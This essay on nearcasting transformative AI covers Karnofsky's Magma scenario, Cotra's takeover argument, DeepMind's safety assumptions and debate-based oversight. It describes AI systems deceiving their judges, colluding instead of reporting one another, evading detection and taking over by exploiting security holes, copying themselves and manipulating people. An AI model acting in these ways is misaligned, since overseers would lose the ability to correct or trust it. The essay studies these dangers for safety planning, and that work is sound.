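The planner still has to choose a probability of early arrival, and much of the argument depends on that choice. Here "early" means by about the spring of 2031. Ord gives roughly a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI by then, which makes the break-even ratio 4 to 1. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gives about 50% for the full automation of AI research by March 2031, according to Coefficient Giving's *Timelines to what?*, so on his view almost any leverage advantage is enough. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel doesn't reach 20% until 2039, so its ratio for 2031 must be well above 4 to 1. Full automation of AI research would probably happen before the events in the other two forecasts, which explains some of the difference but surely not all of it.

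### Whether early effort really counts for more

Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly named Open Philanthropy, published one of the few attempts to quantify leverage. It assumes that important decisions about AI will fall both before and after any one milestone, so a planner should ask when they will be made. Greenblatt roughly estimated that 15% of the importance falls before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. Compared with effort aimed at 2029–2036, Coefficient Giving then counts effort aimed at the period before 2029 three times as heavily and effort aimed at later years one third as heavily. The rescaled shares are as follows.

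| Period | Importance of decisions | Leverage multiplier | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Greenblatt argues for such multipliers because fewer people will be working on the problem if AI comes soon, and those people can target their work better, since they already know the likely companies, methods and political leaders. The specific values have much less support. Greenblatt adapted them from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, and concedes that they may be totally wrong.

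MacAskill and Taylor argue that people who favour the early case leave out how much their resources could grow. They put the past growth of the effective altruism community, from which much of the AI safety field came, at 10 to 25% a year. At that rate, its resources would multiply by between 2.1 and 6 from 2027 to 2035. At the top of the range, growth alone could more than cancel a threefold advantage for early effort. But the community might instead shrink or lose interest in the problem, and other people's resources would also grow, leaving less for any one group to add.

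They also separate the chance of preventing an AI takeover from the value of the future if people do prevent it. Preventing a takeover is worth less if a small group then seizes power anyway. Each of them considered full automation of AI research arriving in 2027, 2035 or 2045, estimated four probabilities for each year assuming no AI takeover, and multiplied the four together. Taylor's estimates are below.

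| Probability of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Good enough values among those in power | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection and of compromise between values | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| Product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

(The published product for 2045 is 0.14, but the four factors multiply to 0.16.) By her figures, the future is worth 29% more if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027. By MacAskill's, it is worth 54% more. The middle date, 2035, does best because a very fast transition makes a coup more likely, while a late one makes an authoritarian China more likely to lead.

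This makes early work harder to justify. If transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving in 2027 and otherwise arrives in 2035, a person must be able to reduce takeover risk by 5.2 to 6.2 times as much in the early case to break even, rather than 4 times. The extra precision is spurious because MacAskill and Taylor describe many of the inputs as "illegible guesses" and say that on another day they might have ranked the short timeline highest. Their distinction between risk and value is more useful than their numbers.

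The danger of an early arrival also affects the leverage of working on it, but more danger doesn't always mean more leverage. Oscar Delaney sets out considerations on both sides in *What timelines to act on*. Someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely overall may find most of the danger in unusually early arrivals and should concentrate there, while someone who thinks early arrival almost hopeless may do better to work on later cases, where success is possible. Suppose a project multiplies the odds of survival by 1.1. If survival has a 50% chance without the project, the project adds 2.4 percentage points. It adds only about 0.5 points if the chance is 5%, and about 0.8 if it is 90%. The higher risk in early scenarios is therefore a reason to work on them only if that risk isn't already overwhelming.

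### Different answers for different people

Leverage depends on who is acting as well as on when transformative AI arrives. MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start work on preventing AI takeover at once should focus on short timelines. They think funders should focus on timelines closer to 2035, since money is easier to use when projects have time to grow, and a slower transition might let funders pay for large amounts of AI labour on safety. For work on making the future better if there is no takeover, they tentatively favour still longer timelines. Someone who needs three years of training before doing anything useful has almost no leverage over an arrival in 2027, so preparing for a later arrival is better for them unless the 2027 arrival is certain.

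Coefficient Giving applies its leverage weights to a person who is considering a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028. The degree would make each later year of work 40% more effective until 2036. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, seven years of ordinary work are worth the same as five years of improved work. Spreading the probability of arrival over many dates favours the degree slightly. Adding the leverage weights favours skipping the degree, because the student would miss the period with 44% of the weight in return for a 40% improvement over periods with 43% of it.

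Ord is more favourable to slow projects. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect. With a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book keeps 80% of its expected value. He also cites Giving What We Can, the charitable giving organisation he and MacAskill started in 2009. It took 17 years to pass 10,000 members, and no three-year plan would have produced it. He guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI.

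The 80% figure holds only if influence is worth the same in every future. If it is worth four times as much in the early ones, a book that comes out too late for them loses half its expected value. Ord acknowledges that early work has this extra value and says that it sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. His disagreement with Greenblatt is therefore partly about p and partly about which projects are valuable enough to be worth doing after the discount.

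Delaney also argues for doing urgent work first, even if early arrival is less likely than not. People who wrongly prepare for early arrival will still have time to change course, but people who prepare for 2040 can't recover if AI arrives in 2028. The argument doesn't apply to movements, treaties and new research fields, which take many consecutive years and can't be rushed at the end.

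## Stating what is assumed and what is held as it is today

A planner who prepares for transformative AI to arrive early still has to describe the world at that point. The description "otherwise relatively similar to today's" is too vague to reason from, because readers will disagree about which similarities matter. In 2022, Karnofsky therefore listed five properties of the situation he had in mind.

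### The five assumptions

Karnofsky's nearcast follows one AI company, Magma, a choice he calls "purely for convenience" because he would say largely the same things about other leading companies. Following one company gives the nearcast a definite decision-maker, and a reader can ask what Magma's leaders know and can do. But the rivals have no plans of their own, so a writer who wants to study how two companies bargain would have to add a second company with its own plans.

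The scenario assumes that Magma's leaders have good reason to think they can build something like PASTA soon, say within a year, and that they haven't already built it without noticing. What they know matters as much as the date, because leaders who didn't see it coming would have no reason to take unusual precautions, and leaders who had already built it without noticing would first have to find out.

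Magma trains its systems by what Cotra calls human feedback on diverse tasks. In Karnofsky's simplified picture, people give an AI a thumbs up when they approve of what it has done and a thumbs down when they don't, across a broad range of tasks, until it is very good at earning approval. Researchers may have improved on the transformer by then, but systems still learn by trial and error, and people understand little of what goes on inside them. These assumptions determine which dangers appear in the nearcast. The obvious one is that the people judging the AI make mistakes, and Magma can't look inside the system to check what it has learned from them.

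Magma can also deploy a system 6 to 24 months later than it otherwise would without a competitor deploying a similar but less safe one in the meantime. Without any room for delay, each precaution would let a competitor go first, though Magma would face no dilemma if it could wait forever. Karnofsky gives two possible reasons for the delay: Magma may be well ahead in money, algorithms or talent, or its closest competitors may be about as cautious as it is. These would call for different advice, since Magma could lose a technical lead through theft, while shared caution lasts only as long as the competitors keep it up. The whole scenario could last longer than 6 to 24 months if Magma manages to stay ahead.

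Otherwise the world has changed fairly little. AI has many new commercial uses and perhaps a substantial effect on the economy. But it can't yet fully automate science, nobody can use it to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, and the world economy is not growing by more than 30% a year (very roughly ten times its current rate). So an analyst can assume familiar governments, laws and companies.

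### Cotra's argument

Karnofsky took the training method and the reason to fear it from Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022). Cotra imagines Magma training a single model, Alex, to do research from a computer as a human scientist would. Alex first learns to predict and imitate, then Magma rewards it for performing well on a wide range of difficult tasks. It becomes a creative planner and comes to understand its own situation very well, including the blind spots of the people who judge it. Because those people sometimes misjudge its work, training favours a model that always looks safe and deceives them when that earns more reward. This does limited damage in the laboratory, but Magma then deploys many copies of Alex to do research, and people understand less and less of what the copies are doing. At that point, seizing control becomes the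 best way for Alex to secure high rewards, or to pursue most other goals. Cotra concludes that an AI takeover is more likely than not if companies race to train the most powerful models they can, this kind of training is enough to produce transformative AI, and companies take only basic and obvious precautions against a takeover.

Cotra assumed racing and weak precautions to see what would happen if people didn't respond to warning signs, not because she believed the assumptions. In her experience, discussions of how likely a takeover is often turned into discussions of that response, so she left it out. Karnofsky put it back in, so he has to assume that Magma has time for some delay, while Cotra doesn't. Her "more likely than not" describes a baseline under her assumptions, and quoting it as her forecast omits those conditions.

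She simplified in other ways too. Magma trains Alex from scratch in one giant run, keeps the laboratory cleanly separate from the outside world, and produces one general scientist instead of a team of specialised models. She actually expected slower progress, more division of labour among models, and systems that would learn mostly on the job over many years. But she thought transformative AI had a more than 5% chance of arriving within ten years, and that the sooner it came, the more likely it was to come roughly as she described.

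The simplified story also helped her see where she disagreed with a few machine learning researchers. They had told her that they thought this route to transformative AI was much more likely than she did, but that the overall danger was much smaller, so they must have disagreed with her about what would happen on that route. If she could persuade them that the route was very dangerous, they would have to raise their estimate of the total risk, given how likely they thought the route was.

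### A world like today's with a year to go

Karnofsky admits that his assumptions imply a fast takeoff. If transformative AI is a year away and the world still looks much like today's, it is about to change extremely quickly. He expected the real transition to be less abrupt, though still much faster than most people imagine.

The world could look ordinary a year before PASTA either because progress is so steep at the end that nobody has a nearly capable system until shortly beforehand, or because Magma has had such systems for some time but businesses have been slow to adopt them. Karnofsky's list is compatible with both. In the first case, Magma's safety researchers would have hardly any time to study a close predecessor of the dangerous system, but in the second they may have had access to one for years while the public noticed little.

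Karnofsky kept the scenario partly for the reasons he gave for nearcasting in general. He also argued that worlds where transformative AI arrives sooner probably have faster takeoffs, so a planner preparing for an early arrival should take a fast takeoff more seriously than someone thinking about AI in general. That seems right, but a fast takeoff could be more likely in those worlds and still be less likely than a slower one.

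Forethought objects to the assumption that little else will have changed, since other kinds of AI may transform the world before AGI arrives. In its view, people who focus on AGI and ignore those earlier changes are implicitly betting on a sudden breakthrough in a familiar world, unless the same actions would be best in any case. They could defend the bet by arguing that AGI will arrive too quickly for other AI technologies to develop and spread first, or that people today have unusual leverage if it does. Forethought finds neither argument very compelling. It grants that adoption can cause real delays, but points out that people may adopt a technology quite suddenly once it is good enough. It also doubts that those who want to help are well placed in practice to do so if the breakthrough is sudden.

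The objection matters for Magma because an earlier transformation could change how long the company can delay. Suppose AI has already created huge fortunes and put many people out of work. Governments may be struggling to keep up with industry, more competitors may be able to pay for a giant training run, and Magma may be unable to delay for six months. Alternatively, suppose AI has already made it much easier for people to find reliable information and negotiate with one another. Then the leading companies might be able to agree on a joint delay of several years and check that everyone is keeping to it.

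Forethought adds that people may be able to influence which transformation comes first. It considers the sudden path unusually dangerous, so it might be worth speeding up coordination tools to get off that path. A nearcaster who holds the rest of the world fixed will never reach this recommendation, because the assumption excludes it. Anything else the nearcaster holds fixed has the same effect, so an analyst who assumes a delay of 6 to 24 months won't discover how valuable it would be to negotiate for 36.

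### Inserting the AI or learning that it is coming

Conditioning on transformative AI arriving early means asking what else would probably be true of the world if it did. An analyst can instead add the AI to today's world and hold everything else fixed, which can give different probabilities.

As an example with invented figures, suppose an analyst thinks AI companies are equally likely to be in an all-out race or to be developing the technology calmly. In a racing world, AI has a 30% chance of arriving early and a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe whenever it arrives. In a calm world, both chances are 10%. These odds can be pictured as 200 possible worlds, 100 of each kind.

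| | Racing | Calm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible worlds | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Catastrophes if AI arrives early in every world | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Worlds where AI does arrive early | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Catastrophes in those worlds | 9 | 1 | 10 |

If the analyst inserts early AI into all 200 worlds, 40 end in catastrophe, so the risk is 20%. But AI actually arrives early in only 40 of the worlds, and 30 of those are racing. Ten of these early-arrival worlds end in catastrophe, so the risk given early arrival is 25%. When the analyst inserts early AI into the other 160 worlds, the risk is just under 19%.

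The risk is five points higher when AI arrives early because early arrival is evidence of a racing world. The date itself doesn't affect the risk within either kind of world. Someone preparing for the worlds in which AI arrives early should use 25%. The 20% figure would be right if a lucky discovery, equally likely in racing and calm worlds, brought the date forward. If an early date also left people less time to prepare, both figures would be higher.

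The same reasoning applies to Magma's delay. Suppose Magma can delay for at most 6 months in a racing world and 24 in a calm one. If the two are equally likely, the average is 15 months. But three quarters of the worlds with early arrival are racing, so the average among them is 10.5 months. An analyst who judged a comfortable delay from today's world might choose one that is too long for the early-arrival case the nearcast is about.

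An advantage of early arrival is that transformative AI is more likely to resemble current systems, so safety research on those systems is more likely to apply. In his nearcast, Karnofsky infers a faster takeoff from the early date, but he stipulates that the economy is still fairly ordinary and that Magma has 6 to 24 months to spare. An analyst can reasonably do both, as long as readers can tell which assumptions are inferred from the date.

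### How an AI developer states its assumptions

Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AGI is a useful comparison because the company could end up in Magma's position. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) addresses a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It states five assumptions about how developers will reach that level and explains how each affects the plan.

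| Assumption | Effect on the plan |
|---|---|
| Developers will keep using the current approach: more computation and data, learning and search, and better algorithms | Favour precautions that fit today's training methods |
| AI won't stop improving when it matches the most capable people | Use AI to help people supervise AI |
| The date is very uncertain, but 2030 or earlier is plausible | Prepare precautions that the company can introduce quickly at any time |
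| AI may accelerate its own development | Give AI more of the work on safety |
| AI's general abilities won't jump far if inputs such as computation and research effort grow gradually | Test the plan as abilities improve, and leave far more powerful systems for later |

Shah and colleagues name two developments that would prove their assumption about the current approach wrong. If progress slows drastically before AI becomes dangerous, much of their research will lose its relevance, but the danger will also be less pressing. If another approach replaces the current one, they will have to fundamentally rethink their plan. They argue that neither is likely in the near future. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, and they cite an analysis that found a run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's could be feasible by 2030. They concentrate on evidence about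 the five years to 2030 and expect to revise their assumptions later.

The assumptions about acceleration and gradual progress may seem to conflict, but they concern different quantities. To explain acceleration, the paper uses a standard model of research:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, I is the research effort spent improving it, and θ is a constant. With a higher β, further improvements become harder to find more quickly. With a higher λ, extra effort speeds up progress more. If AI does all the research, running on a fixed stock of computers, research effort grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster. With a difference of 0.5, for example, software that is four times as efficient improves at twice the rate. Shah and colleagues consider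 the evidence on whether returns are this high mixed, but good enough to plan for the possibility.

Even in this runaway case, abilities could rise smoothly with the effort and computation put into them, while the calendar time between one level and the next gets shorter. In Karnofsky's fast takeoff, Magma could therefore pass through every intermediate level of ability and still get from a familiar world to transformative AI within a year. Its researchers would have intermediate systems to test but very little time to test them, and they would probably need AI to do much of the testing.

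Shah and colleagues rely heavily on the assumption that AI progress will have no large jumps. They concede that if AI went in a single step from current chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, they would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem. One commentator, in *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*, called the assumption "scary as all hell". The alarm is understandable, since the assumption lets Google put off the hardest cases. That doesn't make it false, but Google has an obvious interest in its being true, so the evidence for it deserves close scrutiny.

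The list contains nothing like Magma's 6 to 24 months. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that restraint by careful developers may achieve little if an incautious one races ahead, but they treat racing as a governance problem and leave it out of the paper. Their precautions against misuse do rely on something like Karnofsky's focus on one company, because they assume that dangerous abilities will first appear in the most advanced models of centralised developers, who can restrict access to them. If people could get the same abilities by combining several parts that were each easy to reproduce, restricting access to one of them wouldn't help.

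Readers can also mistake a carefully stated assumption for a prediction. Nolan (2025), in *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*, correctly reported that human-level AI "could plausibly arrive by 2030", but the headline presented this possibility, which the company wanted to be ready for, as a forecast.

### Questions to ask about the assumptions

The following questions help a reader judge whether a nearcast's assumptions are explicit, fit together, and weren't chosen for comfort.

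1. Could anyone show that the assumption is false? "The world has changed little" is hard to dispute, whereas people can check whether the economy is growing by less than 30% a year.
2. Does the writer believe it? Some assumptions are beliefs, some are simplifications, and some are baselines that the writer expects to be false, like Cotra's weak precautions.
3. Can all the assumptions hold at once? It helps to describe the year before the nearcast begins. If no believable year leads up to it, the writer needs to change an assumption or explain the gap.
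4. Has the writer considered what an early arrival implies about the rest of the world, or only moved the date?
5. What happens to the advice if the assumption is wrong? Some errors make the plan unnecessary, while others make it useless when people need it most.
6. Does the assumption make the problem easier? In his deployment piece, Karnofsky supposes that Magma and the monitoring body IAIA both act well and trust each other. He admits that this is a rosy picture and uses it to bring out as many strategies as possible. A reader should go through those strategies and mark the ones that would fail if either of them were incompetent or distrusted the other.

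## Working out what the main actors should do

After setting his assumptions, Karnofsky asks what Magma should do with the 6 to 24 months it has. He discusses the alignment problem first and then the deployment problem, although the two interact because the time Magma can spend making its AI safe depends on what its competitors are doing.

### Acting and waiting

Magma could contribute to a catastrophe by deploying its AI or by holding it back. Karnofsky defines action risk as the danger that Magma deploys a very powerful system, perhaps to cure cancer or just to make money, and it turns out to be misaligned. He thinks such a system might be able to take over with nothing more than free access to the internet, by exploiting security holes, copying itself until the copies rivalled the human population in number, and manipulating people into helping. Inaction risk is the danger that Magma refrains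 and somebody else, quite possibly less careful, deploys a dangerous system.

So Magma can't solve the problem by choosing not to build transformative AI. Its goal is to reduce the chance that anyone causes a catastrophe, without causing one itself. Safe AI could help in several ways.

- Safe systems working throughout the economy could patch security holes, watch for dangerous activity, and compete with misaligned systems for money and influence. They have to be at least as powerful, taken together, as the unsafe ones, so this mostly buys time, and Magma may have to do it again with each new generation.
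- They could speed up alignment research. Magma could share the results with its competitors, which would reduce inaction risk as well as action risk.
- They could help governments and companies monitor one another without exposing trade secrets, or design an agreement to slow down.
- They could help a government enforce such an agreement, including by military means. Karnofsky admits that this raises many concerns of its own.

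Magma's plan relies on trustworthy AI to help make AI trustworthy, which looks circular. Karnofsky proposes handling this in small steps. Magma would align systems slightly more capable than people, then use them to supervise slightly more capable ones, and would avoid ever having an untrusted system far more powerful than its trusted ones.

### What Magma wants from its AI

Ideally, the AI would pursue whatever people would want it to if they fully understood what it was doing. Karnofsky calls this value-alignment and doubts that Magma can train for it directly, since people don't know what they would want if they understood much more than they do. He also lists some properties that may be easier to train.

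- Honesty means giving non-deceptive answers to fairly straightforward questions. Magma could ask whether a particular person will be safe, informed and free from unusual manipulation if it follows the AI's advice. Honest answers would close off many routes to a takeover.
- Corrigibility means allowing people to alter the system or shut it down.
- Legibility means helping people follow the system's reasoning. Suppose Magma asks for a solar panel twice as cost-efficient as the best available. An illegible system might supply baffling code and factory instructions, and offer only its past successes as a reason to trust them. A legible one would explain the engineering well enough for a team to work out the rest.

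Magma can reward only what its judges can see, so it may train a system that only appears to have these properties. A system that always accepts correction in the laboratory may be corrigible, or it may not yet have found a reliable way to escape. Karnofsky would still have Magma train for all of these properties, because he knows of no method that clearly produces any one of them.

### Training and testing

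In Karnofsky's scenario, Magma's main work is to try to reward its AI accurately, prepare it for situations unlike its training, close the security holes a misaligned AI could use, and keep testing whether these precautions work. To make rewards more accurate, for example, Magma can split a hard task into pieces that people can check.

It is hard for Magma to prepare its AI for the unfamiliar situation that matters most, a real opportunity to seize power, because it can't safely stage one. It can search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train that behaviour away. Karnofsky imagines five rounds of this, each dealing with the worst 1% of what remains. By the end, Magma would have reached behaviour that occurs in about one training case in ten billion (0.01^5). He warns that the chance of a catastrophe after deployment could still be much higher than that, since the system would meet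 opportunities that no training case contained. A sufficiently capable AI might also be able to tell a real opportunity from the tests it met in training.

For testing, Karnofsky suggests that Magma sometimes re-examine work it has already approved, with a hundred times the usual effort. If an audit uncovers deception, Magma should conclude that its methods are failing, look for better ones and warn other developers, rather than penalise the AI and carry on.

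The same reasoning applies to tools for reading an AI's internal state, which were very limited in 2022. If Magma rewards internal states that look honest, the AI may learn to disguise dishonest ones. A tool that Magma has kept out of training is a much better check, because training hasn't taught the AI to defeat it.

### Whether AI systems can police each other

As AI becomes more capable, people will find it harder to supervise without help, so Karnofsky makes "checks and balances" central to Magma's approach. Some AI systems look for deception or dangerous plans in other systems, and because they reason in similar ways, they may notice tricks that people would miss.

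He sees two main ways this could fail. People still have to decide which AI to believe when one accuses another of lying, and the systems might collude. An AI asked to criticise a plan may see that the plan would put AI in charge of the world, expect a reward from whichever systems end up in control, and keep quiet. Magma can make collusion harder by varying its systems' abilities, incentives and access to information. Either problem might appear only once the systems were very advanced, after the arrangement had seemed to work for years.

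Charlotte Siegmann and Eli Lifland, who wrote a response to Karnofsky's analysis, are more pessimistic about people's ability to judge. In a debate, one AI argues for an answer, another argues against it, and a person decides. The original theoretical case for debate assumes that the judge reasons perfectly, but debates between people don't reliably favour the truth. Juries do get most cases right, but Siegmann and Lifland reply that this may be because people are less deceptive and more averse to risk than an AI that cares only about winning.

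The experiments Siegmann and Lifland cite, all from 2022 or earlier, weren't encouraging either. In one, a dishonest debater could often make an argument whose fatal error was very hard to find. In another, AI-written critiques helped people find more flaws in summaries, but Siegmann and Lifland saw no evidence that they helped people tell good summaries from bad ones. These results concern much weaker systems than today's, but the problem still matters because Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan also relies on AI to help people supervise AI.

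Siegmann and Lifland also dispute Karnofsky's claim that even a small increase in the chance of catching deception "could lower the returns to it greatly". They argue that the supervisor must also know which deceptions are hard to catch, so it can penalise them more, and must rarely penalise honest work by mistake. The AI may also have to care about the penalty itself, which training doesn't guarantee.

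An example with invented figures shows how demanding these conditions are. An AI gets 1 point for honest work that the supervisor accepts, 2 for a deception that nobody notices, and 0 for doing nothing. It loses P points whenever the supervisor flags its work. If the supervisor catches half of all deceptions and never raises a false alarm, any penalty makes honesty the better choice. Now suppose the supervisor sets P at 2, believing it catches half of all deceptions, but it actually catches only 5%. Deception then earns 1.8 points on average, compared with 1 for honesty.

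The supervisor could raise the penalty, but honest work that gets flagged by mistake will cost more too.

| Rate of false alarms | Penalty must exceed this for honesty to beat deception | Penalty must stay below this for honest work to beat doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18 | No limit |
| 1% | 23 | 99 |
| 2% | 31 | 49 |
| 3% | 47 | 32 |

With false alarms at 3%, no penalty works. Any penalty large enough to deter deception also makes the AI prefer to do nothing.

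Siegmann and Lifland seem right about deterrence, but catching an AI's deception would also let Magma stop and show the evidence to others. If an AI attempts 50 deceptions, each with an independent 5% chance of discovery, Magma has a 92% chance of catching at least one. Catching deception doesn't help against an AI that behaves perfectly until it has one good chance to take over, which is the kind Karnofsky fears most.

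### What decides whether Magma succeeds

Karnofsky suspects that people disagree about alignment partly because some think many things must fail before there is a catastrophe, while others think many things must go right to prevent one. He accepts neither view, and thinks a few facts, if Magma could learn them, would make him very optimistic or very pessimistic almost regardless of everything else.

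One uncertainty is whether training naturally produces systems that behave well only to earn approval. If it doesn't, Magma can find bad behaviour and train it away in the usual way. Karnofsky knows people who expect training to avoid this problem, but he thinks that's unlikely. Another uncertainty is how much more capable the AI is than its supervisors. If the gap becomes very large, he expects none of Magma's precautions to work, and he believes many of the most confident pessimists have a sudden jump of this kind in mind. Optimists reply that Magma could run a powerful algorithm on fewer computers to get a system only slightly ahead of its supervisors. Karnofsky found this plausible and didn't know the counter-argument.

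If neither extreme holds, much depends on checks and balances and on how careful the companies are. An incautious company might let a fairly capable system escape early and leave security holes for later systems to use. Being careful also takes time, and spending more money can't always speed it up. For example, AI might quickly find and fix individual security flaws, but developing a secure operating system might take much longer.

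Karnofsky gives no point estimate of the chance of an AI takeover in this scenario, but he has little sympathy for estimates below 10% or above 90%. That range is very wide, even though he had simplified the question as much as he could. The simplification did give him a list of things to find out, such as whether AI systems collude, and researchers can begin to study these before anyone builds transformative AI.

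### Deciding when to deploy

In the deployment analysis, Karnofsky supposes that Magma has made progress on alignment and asks what it should do about other actors. He also introduces IAIA, a hypothetical International AI Agency whose name recalls the International Atomic Energy Agency. It could range from a private nonprofit that companies voluntarily allow to monitor them to an agency backed by a treaty. Karnofsky mostly imagines a flexible body that gets its power from its reputation, employs excellent people, and makes recommendations that governments usually follow.

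He divides events into three phases, with fuzzy boundaries.

1. Nobody yet has an AI that is both transformative and reliably aligned. Magma works on alignment, protects its systems from thieves and from escape, and looks for deals with competitors, including mergers, that would reduce the pressure to race. It publishes evidence about the dangers. IAIA monitors projects and presses companies to take precautions. It might also offer an endorsement that gives careful companies better access to computing power.
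2. Magma has such an AI, but others could still deploy misaligned ones. It uses its systems to improve security and alignment methods, and tries to keep them ahead of less safe ones. IAIA could require other developers' systems to do as well in safety tests as if they had been trained with the best known methods.
3. The danger from misaligned AI has become very low everywhere. People could still use obedient AI to seize power and impose a bad regime permanently. Magma might support a coalition of governments it considers beneficial, while IAIA tries to broker a compromise among rivals.

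Karnofsky avoids saying that Magma has "solved" alignment in the second phase. He expects developers to face a new alignment problem with each more capable system, so success with one doesn't guarantee success with the next.

Throughout, Magma and IAIA must choose what to tell whom. Sharing a description of a security flaw helps even careless companies protect themselves, but sharing the trained model would let those companies deploy it. Much information is both useful and risky to share, because a method for making AI safer may also make it more powerful, and proof that AI is dangerous may reveal how capable it has become. Karnofsky would share some of this with cautious competitors and withhold it from the public. He doesn't say how Magma would decide which competitors are cautious, though Magma would have an obvious stake in that decision.

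The second phase could go wrong even if Magma does everything well. Dangerous developers might outspend careful ones, or alignment methods might stop working on more advanced systems. Attack might be so much easier than defence that a few misaligned systems could do catastrophic damage even if most systems were aligned. In that case, IAIA might recommend that governments suppress dangerous projects by any means necessary, including cyberattacks and the threat of military force. As a last resort, Magma might deploy a system with a real chance of causing a catastrophe because others were about to deploy something worse. Karnofsky wants a high bar for this, since whoever makes the decision will tend to believe the world is better off if they act first.

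All of this assumes that Magma and IAIA are good actors and see each other that way. Without that trust, Magma would have to rely on measures that don't need IAIA's cooperation, such as its own security, and IAIA might treat Magma as an adversary. Monitoring and selective sharing would be weakened most, because both require Magma to reveal things that a hostile or incompetent agency could misuse.

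Siegmann and Lifland add that the most careful company may not end up with the safest AI, a possibility Karnofsky gives little attention. Suppose one company has a 10% chance of producing a well-aligned system and a less careful rival has a 4% chance. When the careful company tests its system, the results will usually be bad. Its estimate that the system is well aligned may well fall below 4%, and then it should prefer to let the rival try. They suggest companies agree beforehand to deploy whichever system proves best aligned. Such an agreement would be hard to negotiate, but it would reduce some of the temptation for companies to believe their own test results.

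### A company without a comfortable lead

*Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, a later plan on LessWrong, borrows the name Magma for a responsible AI company that may not be ahead of its competitors. It assumes that AI will surpass top human experts in less than three years and considers three possible outcomes for Magma. Magma might hand AI research over to systems at least as trustworthy and capable as its own staff, or it might join a long, coordinated pause, which is the preferred outcome if achievable. If neither happens, Magma might give up its position in the race so that it can put more resources into safety and make its warnings more credible.

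Under the plan, Magma develops more powerful AI at nearly full speed until AI makes software research about three times as fast, giving up no more than about 5% of its pace for safety. Most of its safety resources go into preparation, which includes warning people about the risks, working on security strong enough to resist governments, and getting ready to use AI for safety research. The argument for preparing is that much of the research will happen late. If AI makes researchers ten times as productive for eight months, they will do more than six years' work, but without a plan they could waste much of it.

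The plan is weakest at the threshold. A company that wants to race can readily follow the early advice, but the plan then depends on that company noticing the threefold speed-up and being willing to slow down while others continue. Work that can't be sped up tenfold, such as Karnofsky's secure operating system, would also need to start much earlier.

Readers weren't sure that dropping out would achieve much. One guessed there might be a 15% chance that the other major actors would listen if the leading company shut down and announced that its AI had done something extremely dangerous, but expected them to ignore a company that wasn't in the lead.

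### Stories of failure and success

Karnofsky's failure story describes what might happen if companies skip most of this. It begins with customer service systems that sometimes give false or offensive answers. Companies train the bad answers away, and some people conclude that the market will make AI safe. Later, companies give AI open-ended instructions, such as to design a car that outsells the existing ones, and reward it for results. When they catch systems deceiving people or stealing money, they train that behavior away too, and the systems learn to consider whether people will ever find out.

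In the middle of the story, two employees argue about a chart that shows concerning incidents becoming rarer as the models grow more powerful. One expects a big enough model to have essentially none. The other replies that the systems may just be getting better at avoiding detection. If honest systems and skilful deceivers would produce the same chart, the company can't use it to work out which kind it has. The company carries on because its competitors will. AI systems go on to manage company finances and drone fleets. By the time researchers can read the systems' internal states well enough to see signs of power-seeking, calls for a halt come too late.

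In both success stories, the main actors behave much better than these companies. Cautious developers also have the most advanced systems and enough time to make them safe before careless developers catch up.

### Success without dignity

Karnofsky then asked whether people could avoid an AI takeover without behaving so well. The title of his 2023 piece, "Success without dignity", refers to Yudkowsky's proposal, a year earlier, that people stop expecting to survive and try to help humanity "die with dignity". Karnofsky imagines a future with very little dignity, in which good ideas go unused and even the best AI companies employ reckless people. He still gives the world a better than 10% chance of avoiding takeover in that future.

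He starts with AI at roughly human level, which he thinks might be easy to align, though he also finds it plausible that aligning it will be extremely hard. A model trained on a huge amount of human writing may have a good concept of what its supervisor wants, and a little further training might make it act on that. Even basic audits by the company would make deceiving the supervisor a harder strategy to learn. Companies also have commercial reasons to look for bad behaviour, such as avoiding lawsuits.

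Karnofsky's case rested partly on how companies trained models at the time. Training consisted overwhelmingly of predicting text, with only a tiny amount of reinforcement learning, so models had few opportunities to be rewarded for deceiving their judges. He guessed that the situation would get worse, and it did. By 2025 and 2026, leading companies were using much more reinforcement learning, often rewarding the results of long tasks, and researchers had found models that recognised when they were being tested.

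Even if the early systems are safe, the world still has to prevent anyone from deploying dangerous ones. AI would speed up both safety research and research on more powerful AI. Karnofsky points out that safety research wouldn't have to keep pace forever, because one big success could change the situation. Researchers might find a cheap alignment method that works on much more capable systems, or demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments impose strict monitoring. AI might also become so good at fixing security holes that people could contain even very capable systems. Aligned systems would then outnumber misaligned ones and could help maintain that majority.

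He answers three objections to this picture.

- AI may become far more powerful than its supervisors before anyone has safe systems at human level. Karnofsky expects an explosive takeoff by historical standards, with perhaps only months between human-level AI and far more capable AI. But AI workers could get a lot done in those months. The growth might also come partly from running more copies, which would be easier to control than growth in what each copy can do.
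- It may be very hard to build even human-level AI without giving it ambitious goals of its own. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes this view. Karnofsky doesn't think that today's methods clearly produce such goals.
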